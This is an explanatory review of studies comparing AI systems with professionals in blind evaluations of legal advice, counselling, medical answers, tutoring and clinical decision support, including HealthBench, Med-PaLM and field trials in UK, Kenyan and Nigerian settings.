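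They also had a Qwen model judge 500 of the comparisons. It ranked the AI systems in roughly the same order as the researchers had, but it put the human drafts near the bottom, while the researchers had put them first. Differences in taste among the researchers don't fully explain this disagreement, since pairs of them agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to provide reward could train models away from what researchers want in a review.

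### Legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) with advice from three British lawyers. They wrote 18 cases about traffic, planning and property, based on questions from Reddit. The lawyers, one of whom was an author of the study, gave short written advice without pay. Members of the public then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice.

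Participants who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. When the test was repeated with a second group, ChatGPT again rated higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. Participants who saw a label naming the source rated the lawyers' advice 7.30 on average, and ChatGPT's lead shrank to an insignificant 0.12 points. Seeing the label may have reminded people that they ought to trust a lawyer.

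In a third experiment, 110 participants tried to tell the lawyers' advice from the model's. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The first two groups were therefore mostly judging the advice without knowing who had written it.

Readers favored ChatGPT's advice even though it was shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. It used longer words and sentences, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. The format may also have put the lawyers at a disadvantage. They rarely advise a client in a single paragraph, and they tend to hedge because a mistake could damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

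Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, and in one case ChatGPT and the lawyer gave a homeowner conflicting advice. The homeowner said the council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT treated this as a breach of the planning rules and recommended doing what the council said. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Following the wrong answer could mean giving up the fence for no reason or facing enforcement action. The ratings measure how persuasive the advice was, and a lay reader has little basis for judging which answer is correct.

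Law professors are better placed to judge, and they also preferred AI answers in a blind comparison reported in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen US professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law and their own answers, then judged answers from AI systems and from one another (University of Copenhagen, *Law Professors prefer AI*, 2026). They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

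The AI systems did about as well as the best professor in the group, and so better than a typical one, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the professors' in length and structure (Stanford University, 2026), so the professors were not simply rewarding longer or tidier text. The matching also means that the AI answers were not quite what a student would get from a chatbot.

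The experiment is much stronger evidence of legal quality than the lay ratings, but it concerns teaching, and students' questions about contracts usually come with the facts settled. Neither experiment tested finding out what happened, which a lawyer often has to do before advising a client.

Professionals may also recognise a model's writing more easily than the public does. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), legal experts graded anonymous scripts written by people and by models for Indian law exams. In their comments, the experts often said they suspected that an AI had written the answer, because the styles were so different. Such suspicions can influence a grade even when the scripts are anonymous.

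### Counselling

In counselling, a reply has to make someone feel understood as well as give sensible advice. For *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and had 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, respond to them. Unlike the experts in many earlier comparisons, these professionals knew they were competing with ChatGPT. They had a month to write, and they voted on which of one another's replies to enter in the contest.

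The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a long prompt that defined good therapy by qualities such as empathy and respect for cultural differences. They chose the best of its replies as well. A panel of 830 members of the US public then saw one reply to each scene, rated it on five similar qualities and guessed who had written it.

ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 on a scale from 5 to 35, and the therapists' averaged 26.1. The difference is only about a third of a point on each seven-point question, though Hatch and colleagues call it large. Participants correctly identified the source of 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, hardly better than chance.

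The ratings depended much more on who participants thought had written a reply. Replies averaged 29.5 when participants believed a therapist had written them and 23.8 when they believed ChatGPT had. Hatch and colleagues see this as a bias against AI. However, the same people rated the replies and guessed who wrote them, so some may have attributed a reply to ChatGPT because they disliked it. The legal experiment avoids this problem because Schneiders and colleagues randomly chose which participants saw the labels.

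ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists' and more positive in tone. A language-processing program scored ChatGPT's replies higher for empathy, but adjusting for length and types of word reduced that advantage by two-thirds, although 36 replies are too few for a precise estimate. A single reply also leaves out most of what a therapist does, such as asking what happened next, noticing that one partner has gone quiet, and changing course.

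### Lay judges and expert judges

In law, members of the public and professors both favoured AI answers, but they judged different answers by different standards. The public rated advice they might follow. The professors rated explanations for students about two years later, when the models were several generations newer. Their agreement doesn't show that the professors would have approved of the advice the public liked.

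Hatch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five relationship therapists evaluated a therapy session without being told that an AI had conducted it. They rated the session highly, and only two guessed that the therapist was an AI. This suggests that professionals can be as impressed as the public, but five judges and one session are very little evidence.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) directly compares crowd workers' and experts' ratings of the same summaries, using a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was only 0.02 on coherence and 0.06 on relevance, and it was worse than chance on consistency (−0.35) and fluency (−0.39). The crowd workers did not distinguish between the four criteria, which suggests that they were rating a general impression.

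Two AI judges came closer to the experts' ratings than the crowd workers did on everything except fluency. An AI judge may therefore be a reasonable substitute for experts in rating summaries, even though Zhao and colleagues' Qwen judge badly underrated the human literature reviews. The public and experts might disagree more or less about advice than they do about summaries. But someone who asks for legal advice usually has nothing to check it against, unlike someone reading a summary, who can compare it with the original.

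## Do model answers to medical questions match those of clinicians?

On most tests of written medical answers, the best models now score as high as physicians or higher. An important exception is a 2026 test based on real consultations in China, where physicians with plenty of time did clearly better than the models they were compared with. Models tend to score well because their answers include more relevant information, but they lose points for adding incorrect information. Google's Med-PaLM, which became the standard example of tuning said to help close the gap with experts, showed the same pattern in 2022.

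### How Google tuned Med-PaLM

Med-PaLM started out as Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a record at the time, but its longer answers to patients' questions were much weaker. Retraining the whole model on better answers would have taken a great deal of computation and of clinicians' time. Google's researchers chose instruction prompt tuning because it needs little of either. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* describes the procedure:

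1. Five clinicians in the US and UK wrote answers to a sample of consumer health questions. They then threw out any pair that would not make a good example, usually because they could not give an ideal answer. This left 65 pairs.
2. The researchers froze Flan-PaLM, so that none of its own parameters could change.
3. They created 100 artificial tokens, each a list of 18,432 random numbers.
4. They placed these tokens in front of an ordinary written prompt, which contained instructions, usually some worked examples, and the question.
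5. Training adjusted the numbers in the artificial tokens, and nothing else, until the clinicians' answers became more probable.

The loss is the same as in instruction tuning:

$$L(P) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the written prompt, $y$ is the clinician's answer and $P$ is the block of artificial tokens. The model $\pi$ is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by changing $P$. The block holds 100 × 18,432 numbers, or about 1.84 million, which is between three and four per million model parameters. These sizes come from the preprint of *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, which used only 40 examples. Training lasted 200 steps of 32 examples each, so each example came up about 160 times.

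The researchers used human preference only at the end, when a clinician ranked answers from several finished versions and they kept the best version. They did not use the ranking to train a reward model or the language model itself.

### What the ratings showed

Clinicians wrote answers to 140 questions that were not used in the tuning. Of these, 100 were common web searches, 20 came from people who had written to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 were about medication. Nine clinicians from a separate panel rated these answers and the two models' answers without knowing the source. One clinician rated each answer. Five laypeople in India judged how helpful the answers were.

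| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Showed correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Were helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

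The two models differ only in the learned prefix, so comparing the first two columns is a good test of the tuning. Tuning brought Med-PaLM level with the clinicians on consensus and possible harm and closed most of the gap on omissions, but it did not reduce errors. About 26 of Med-PaLM's 140 answers contained something wrong or inappropriate, compared with two of the clinicians'.

The paper suggests this is probably because tuning taught the model to write in more detail, so it left out less but had more chances to be wrong. As an invented example, suppose Flan-PaLM made five claims per answer and got 3.5% of them wrong. About 16% of its answers would then contain an error. If Med-PaLM made ten claims per answer and got only 2% wrong, about 18% of its answers would contain an error. A model can therefore become more accurate per claim and still give slightly more answers that contain an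 error. To match the clinicians at ten claims per answer, Med-PaLM would need to get only about one claim in 700 wrong.

Med-PaLM's answers had many more errors than the clinicians' but were judged no more harmful. Raters seem to have worried more about missing advice and departures from consensus than about a stray wrong detail, since Flan-PaLM made slightly fewer errors than Med-PaLM but had a harm rating five times higher. The harm ratings are also rough estimates. With about eight potentially harmful answers each from Med-PaLM and the clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points.

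A preliminary check on multiple-choice exams suggested that the tuning had not changed Med-PaLM's medical knowledge. The 65 examples seem to have taught the model what a good reply to a patient includes. The paper concludes that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians", but people who cite the 92.6% often omit this conclusion.

### Med-PaLM 2

Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2, did better in a larger comparison. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians judged its answers to 1,066 consumer questions against answers by other physicians. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with consensus, omissions and likelihood of harm. The physicians' answers were better on the ninth, inaccurate or irrelevant content.

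This result is weak evidence about which training stage helped, because Med-PaLM 2 had a newer base model and Google tuned all its parameters on medical questions instead of learning a prefix. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, adds a small pilot with questions from real medical practice. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of general physicians 65% of the time, but specialists' answers were rated best overall.

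### ChatGPT and the doctors of Reddit

The best-known comparison tested ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot with no medical tuning. Ayers and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, gave it 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on a public Reddit forum. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

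Critics objected mainly to the physicians' answers used for comparison. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. Newer ratings support the objection. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas. In nine, at least 45% of ratings for the physicians' replies were negative, while more than 90% of ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro's were positive. Beating these replies is meaningful for patients who would otherwise ask on the forum, but it does not show that a model matches physicians answering as part of their job.

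*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers with those physicians gave as part of their work, in real-world counselling about medicines. The physicians did better even though their median answer had 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186, so longer answers are not always rated higher. However, the evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers in at least 98.6% of cases, so any prejudice against AI could have affected the ratings. Ayers and colleagues also hid the source, but their judges could probably guess it too, because one answer was typically four times as long as the other.

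The finding about empathy has held up better. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reproduced it with a large online sample, and participants also liked and trusted the chatbot's answers more. The chatbot offered more validation and encouragement and seemed less hurried. But participants rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the actual author was. Chatbot answers attributed to a physician received the highest ratings. Hatch and colleagues found much the same with couple therapy.

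### HealthBench: could physicians improve the models' answers?

By 2025, evaluators were shifting from asking judges which of two answers they preferred to scoring each answer against a list of criteria, as OpenAI's HealthBench does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

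The scoring resembles that of the training rubrics, except that some criteria carry negative points. For the question about blood in phlegm, suppose an answer earns eight points for saying when to go to an emergency department, five for advising a check-up within days and two for naming infection as a common cause, but loses seven for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A short reply with the first two pieces of advice scores 13 out of 15, or 87%. A reply that includes all three items but also recommends the antibiotics scores 53%. A reply that only mentions infection scores 13%, although everything in it is true, so a low score can reflect either dangerous advice or merely a brief answer.

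OpenAI used the test to check whether physicians could improve on its models' answers. Some physicians wrote answers from scratch, while others could edit and add to a model's answers. With models from September 2024, the edited answers scored higher than the originals, and the answers physicians wrote alone scored lowest. DHInsights reports that with models from April 2025, the physicians' versions were no longer significantly better than the models' own.

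This is a stronger result than another win over forum replies, because the physicians could see the model's answer and only needed to add something useful. But the scores reflect only what the criteria cover, so a physician who cut unnecessary paragraphs might have helped a worried patient without earning a point. OpenAI also points out that physicians do not normally write chat-style replies to medical questions.

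Scores on HealthBench then rose quickly. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scores 32.0%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 with reasoning 67.2%. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project that compares medical AI systems, dropped HealthBench from its index because the scores of eight quite different models had become too similar to distinguish the models.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test based on questions from clinicians. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 cases, chosen from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a chatbot about patient care, documentation and medical research. For the human baseline, specialists wrote their own answers with unlimited time and access to the web, which removes the most obvious complaint about earlier comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical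 tasks* gives these scores:

| Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Without extra tools, the leading models were only slightly ahead of the physicians. About 11 points of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead came from what OpenAI built around GPT-5.4, including a search of medical literature. As with OpenScholar, better access to sources seems to have mattered more than a difference in training.

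Later systems have scored higher. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, reached 62.7 without training any model for the task, by dividing the work among several agents that run on Google's models. One agent gathers evidence with medical tools, others reason about particular specialties, and another checks the final answer for safety. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for the company that sells the underlying platform, and they say their lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is within the margin of error.

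*Cura 1T* (2026) reports that further training raised Kimi-K2.6's score from 50.3 to 66.2. Most of the original model's failures came from omissions rather than from doing something wrong. Training on examples that fixed such omissions raised the score to 60.1, but the developers discarded this version because its score on a subset of cases had fallen by 25 points. To produce the final model, they removed boilerplate in the style of medical charts from the training examples, improved the rest and trained for a shorter time. The gain is large, but the model had practised meeting lists of criteria, and the physicians presumably had not.

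*InclusionMed* ran the test again in November 2026 with newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored between 61.4 and 91.2 in each of five types of clinical work, so its overall score must be well above the physicians' 43.7. But Qwen3.8 Max, which ranks ninth in the project's index, scored below the physicians' 43.7 in all six named specialties, and only 23.0 in psychiatry.

The newer models did best on communication with patients. The ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 in that area, compared with 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. On safety and ethics, scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. A patient who judged these models by their explanations could easily overestimate how well they make clinical decisions.

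### How reliable is the model grader?

All these scores depend on a language model's judgement of whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI checked the original HealthBench grader against 60,896 physician judgements on 34 widely applicable criteria, using macro F1, a measure on which perfect agreement scores 1. A coin toss would score about 0.46, because physicians marked most criteria as met. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a smaller Google model scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

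The graders thus agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which is not very well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases where two or more had judged the same point. Differences in how strict the physicians were account for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The rest depends on the individual case. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases might therefore make the scores more reliable.

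Random disagreement has little effect on a score that averages thousands of judgements, but a consistent preference for one kind of answer would skew it. The agreement figures cannot rule out such a preference because they cover only model answers. To test whether the grader is fair to physicians, researchers would need physicians to grade both model and physician answers.

The choice of grader appears to affect scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MeditronFO*'s grader was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the widely shared criteria and more lenient on those written for a particular conversation, so no single correction would make the two comparable. These shifts are smaller than ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over the physicians, but about as large as GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead.

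Scores can also depend on how much of the conversation the system receives. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user asks a follow-up question. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, the standard test program passes on only the last message, so a system may receive "now give me a table of permitted foods" without the earlier messages that identify the diet. Passing on the whole conversation raised their score by five or six points, depending on the grader.

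### Length, hard cases and OpenAI's interest

HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, to keep systems from winning just by writing more. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about six points. Physicians who write briefly are still at a disadvantage, because a longer answer can collect extra points without penalty until it reaches 2,000 characters, or some 300 words. The Reddit physicians' average reply was about a sixth of that length.

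OpenAI also chose the cases to be difficult. About a third come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This probably worked against the models, since a question that a chatbot gets wrong may be routine for a specialist. It makes the physicians' lower scores more surprising, but it also means that none of the scores measures everyday performance. Before the launch, physicians tested ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. The same system scored 59.0 on the benchmark. OpenAI supplied both figures, which differ so much because the first is the share of acceptable answers to ordinary questions, and the benchmark awards points for completeness on hard ones.

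OpenAI designed the test, chose the cases, supplied the grader and entered its own models, and it published the result together with a product for physicians. The data are public, so *InclusionMed* could repeat the test, but it kept GPT-5.4 as the grader. Among the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra came first in all six named specialties. On PhysicianBench, where models must carry out tasks in simulated health records and programs check part of the work, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. OpenAI's models may be better at answering clinicians than at working with records, or its test and grader may suit its models' style of answer. The results are consistent with both explanations.

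### A test that physicians won

Physicians have the advantage over models in a Chinese test, and its design helps explain why. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,620 consultations for *MedRealMM* from JD Health's online hospital, where patients send messages along with photographs, prescriptions and laboratory reports. Each consultation stops where the physician had to make a clinical judgement, and the model writes the next reply. A language model drafted the scoring criteria from the physician's actual reply, and other physicians had the criteria revised until they were satisfied with them.

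For 200 of these cases, the researchers asked physicians to write new replies with ample time and reference materials. These replies scored 60.1, while the physicians' original replies, written during normal, busy service, scored 50.3. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 50.7, about the same as the original replies but well below the new ones. GPT-5.5 scored 38.5.

The models lost because of penalties rather than missing content. Across the whole test, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the original physicians did, but they also incurred more penalties for unsafe, unsupported or contradictory statements. The clinicians found a similar pattern in Med-PaLM's answers four years earlier. HealthBench Professional may favour models because answers lose points mostly through omissions, which a model can avoid more easily than a physician who doesn't want to type a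 long answer.

Several features of the Chinese test may favour physicians. JD Health, which runs the hospital, created the test and applies its own limit on message length. The criteria began with a physician's reply. Among medical specialties, the physicians' largest lead over the best model was 14 points, in traditional Chinese medicine, which is irrelevant to many patients elsewhere. But the unhurried physicians, who had not written the replies behind the criteria, still scored ten points higher than those who had.

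The size of the unhurried physicians' lead over Claude is somewhat uncertain because it may depend on who grades the answers. A panel of physicians gave Claude's answers to another 200 cases an average score of 59.5, while three AI graders gave them between 49.3 and 52.7. The lead would stay the same if physician graders were equally generous to human answers, but most of it would disappear if they were generous only to Claude.

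The models fell furthest behind at the history-taking stage of the consultation, where the original physicians scored about 70 and every model scored below 50. A good reply at that stage is often a question, such as how long the rash has been there or whether the patient takes blood thinners, and the models tended to answer too soon. In *InclusionMed*'s analysis of HealthBench Professional, gathering and clarifying information was likewise the weakest of eight skills for seven of the ten leading models. Their median pass rate for this skill was 66%, compared with 79% for giving advice that a clinician could act on.

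## Does parity in blind comparisons carry over to real work and use?

Models that do well in blind comparisons have not reliably produced better results for the people who use them. In the largest trial with members of the public, people who used chatbots to assess medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used search engines or their own judgement, although the chatbots nearly always identified the condition when tested on their own. Results have been better where a trained professional checks the model's work, but reviewers have noticed more improvement than patients have. In office work, experts now rate the best models' work at least as good as a professional's in most blind comparisons, but similar models still fail most tasks in a deliberately hard test.

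### Before and after the answer

Judges in a blind comparison see only a written question and two written answers, but real advice usually also involves the adviser's questions beforehand and the person's response afterwards. Someone who asks whether blood in phlegm is serious may not think to mention a recent operation, which makes a clot in the lung more likely. A doctor would ask about it. After the doctor answers, the patient may misunderstand, object that the hospital is two hours away, or go home and do nothing.

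*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case in a test. It argues that developers who cite scores on tidy cases to support the use of models in medical consultations are making a claim about a stage that nobody tested. To measure the outcome gap, researchers therefore have to give people the model and observe how well they do with it.

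### Chatbots in the hands of the public

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants, selected to match the UK adult population. Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten conditions. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out, and in another a new mother feels constantly breathless and exhausted. Some participants discussed their scenario with one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. Everyone then named the likely condition and chose where to seek help, such as a GP or an emergency department. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

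The table combines figures from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| Who assessed the scenario | Named the right condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | about 44% |
| People using other sources | over 40% | about the same as chatbot users |

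On their own, the chatbots could name the condition in nearly every case, but most participants who used them did not name it correctly, and chatbot users as a group did significantly worse than participants without a chatbot. The gap between the chatbots alone and the people using them was much smaller for choosing where to go, at 12 points compared with about 60, partly because the chatbots were less accurate at this task. Even if every participant had obtained and followed the advice the chatbots gave on their own, about 44% would still have gone to the wrong place.

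The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), they found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbot sometimes gave misleading information. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine and that they rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. A doctor who heard the second description would probably have asked how quickly the headache began.

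Chatbots often named the right condition during the conversation, but participants did not always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer, according to a GP who worked on the trial, writing in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Bean and colleagues add that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. Longer answers can make this problem worse, even though judges in blind comparisons often reward them for being complete.

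The trial is a limited measure of outcomes because its participants were not ill and only said what they would do. They could not check how their necks felt when a chatbot asked, and they had less reason to persist than a frightened patient. The comparison between the groups is still fair, since all of them worked from the same scenarios.

### Were the chatbots too old?

The trial used chatbots from 2024, and much better ones have since replaced them, so its results may not apply to current models. More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming the condition, because the chatbots alone already did this in 95% of cases. But the trial does not rule out that a newer model could help by asking better questions, giving one clear recommendation and checking that the user had understood it.

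In Gavi's article, the GP replies that studies of newer models in triage suggest the same problems remain. The models' weak history-taking in the 2026 medical tests also suggests this, but those tests didn't measure what people do with a reply. Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial yet with current models and members of the public, so it isn't known how much of the 60-point drop is left.

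Users with some training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on diagnostic cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, about a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right, and none of the others did. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, which many of the Oxford participants could not do. However, the trial was small, and it tested diagnosis on prepared cases, not whether patients recovered.

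### A tutor between the model and the pupil

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, reports better results for a model in live use, in a trial where a qualified teacher read every message before it was sent. The model, LearnLM, was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, in five British secondary schools that already used Eedi's mathematics platform.

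When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. Each tutoring session then went at random either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. Pupils saw the same screen either way. The 17 tutors were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

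Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Help received | Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | Answered any later question in the unit correctly | Answered the first question on the next topic correctly |
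|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring helped pupils correct a mistake far more than hints did, and they worked about equally well. The last column comes closest to measuring what pupils had learned. LearnLM did better there by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM's sessions really were better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves room for doubt.

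The result is for tutors working with LearnLM, so it does not show that LearnLM alone outperforms a tutor. The tutors changed about a quarter of its drafts. In 44.3% of these edits they adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% concerned tone or personality. A judge who read the drafts one at a time might well have admired the extra questions, since they were sound teaching, and would have missed that the pupil was losing patience.

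The platform also gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so LearnLM did not need to work out what the pupil had misunderstood. The Oxford participants had to do much of this kind of work themselves. The researchers acknowledge that this arrangement suits mathematics better than history or literature.

The trial also measured only the next topic in a sequence, and the same pupil could have LearnLM in one session and a human tutor in another, so it can't show the effect of months with either. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial may have understated the difference between the two.

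### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The largest field study of AI clinical advice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can ignore, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it but can overrule it.

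*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care.

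The difference in what patients reported was much smaller. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, and the difference was not significant. Only 39% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Clinicians also needed encouragement to act on the tool's alerts. In the first month, those who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues who could not. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and its staff began to act on the alerts more often. Comparing the AI's advice with a physician's would not have shown whether clinicians acted on it.

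A stricter trial followed in the same network, with an almost identical tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Among 9,347 patients, it occurred in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval corresponds to anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

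Reviewers again liked the AI group's records better. The odds that they considered a diagnosis or a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high as in the other group. Antibiotic prescribing for feverish patients and diagnosis of high blood pressure did not change. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

Better-rated care may have failed to produce clearly better health for at least three reasons. First, the trial may have been too small, since most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues mention an estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. Second, clinicians may have ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. Third,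 the tool may have improved the records more than the care, which would be a bigger problem for blind ratings.

### Better notes or better care?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, could test that third possibility because it had two sets of blind judges. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. Senior doctors from a university and a teaching hospital rated a sample of the plans from the written notes alone.

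The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and said the comments helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones (the difference was 0.9 percentage points and not significant).

Doctors who had only the notes and physicians who had met the patients rated the same plans for 59 patients. The model's help looked more valuable to the doctors who had only the notes. By their ratings, the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower among those revised with the model's help. By the ratings of the physicians who had met the patients, it was 3.6 points lower, which could easily be chance.

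The doctors with the notes may have been right. They had more training than the clinic physicians, and the disagreement mostly concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risks they may have understood better. But the clinic physicians may have known which patients would keep up a demanding treatment. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers had picked cases in which the clinic physicians saw serious potential harm or a large change between the two plans.

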